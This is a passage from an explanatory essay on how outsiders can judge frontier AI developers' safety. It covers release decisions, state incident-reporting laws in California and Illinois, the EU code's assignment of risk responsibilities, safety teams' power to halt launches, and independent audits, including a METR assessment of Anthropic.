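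Security is harder to judge from outside because a company with no known break-ins may have excellent defences or may have failed to notice an intruder. Hired testers can attack the company's systems and report what they find, but a clean result covers only the methods they tried. Public incident reports are unlikely to provide the missing evidence, because under SB 53 the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or contributes to harm on a catastrophic scale.

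Anyone can see whether a company lets people download a model, offers it only through a monitored service or restricts it to selected customers. This release decision is more informative about potential misuse than the company's revenue is.

However, a company that holds a model back from release out of caution may still use it heavily for its own research, where a failure could also do harm. California requires large developers to assess this risk and send the state a summary, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential, so customers and researchers can't use them to compare companies.

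### The power to halt a launch

A company may know that a model is dangerous and release it anyway if nobody with authority objects. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this problem. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks developers of models with systemic risk to assign four responsibilities. Risk owners manage the work that creates the risk, other staff support and monitor them, a board or similar body oversees the whole process, and an assurance function checks that it works. Developers must describe this division in their safety frameworks and give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

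A head of safety may have the formal right to delay a launch but know that the chief executive will overrule anyone who tries. More useful evidence than the job title would be whether that person has ever stopped or delayed a release, who can reverse the decision, and whether the person's pay depends on launching on time. An auditor could get these answers from contracts, meeting records and private interviews. Past delays need careful interpretation, since a company might cite safety to explain a delay that it needed for commercial reasons.

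Checking how much authority a safety team has can distinguish between companies of the same size. For example, two developers might each have 5,000 employees and $50 billion in revenue. At one, the safety team reports to the executive who sets launch dates. At the other, it reports to the board, and each release needs its approval. If a test finds a serious problem two days before a launch, the second team has a much better chance of stopping the release.

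### Harm per use

Of these checks, the rate of harm per use is closest to what most people mean by safety. To calculate it, a regulator could require companies to report how many incidents occur and how much their systems are used, as US rules partly do for driverless cars.

The new state laws won't produce such a rate for AI developers. California must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents from 2027, but it will combine all companies' incidents without naming the companies. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Illinois requires reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Faster reports help officials respond to emergencies, but they don't provide the missing figures on use.

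Publishing incident rates could also encourage companies to look less thoroughly for incidents. If a company recorded 100 incidents in a billion tasks last year and then cut half its investigations team, it might record 50 in a billion this year and appear twice as safe. A regulator would need to check how each company finds incidents before comparing their rates.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor can check a company's claims against evidence the company won't publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure isn't enough because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Customers therefore need to know an audit's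 level and scope to judge what it shows.

California lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first state to require one. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. Auditors may be reluctant to upset the developers that hire them. A company with weak rules can also pass a compliance audit. If its safety framework requires only ten tests before release and it runs all ten, it has followed the framework, even if a careful developer would have run a hundred.

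An outsider with good access to an AI company can learn things that its revenue and share price don't reveal. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used internal data from Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published that November, found that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

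METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic makes its work more credible than an audit that only repeats a company's claims. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.
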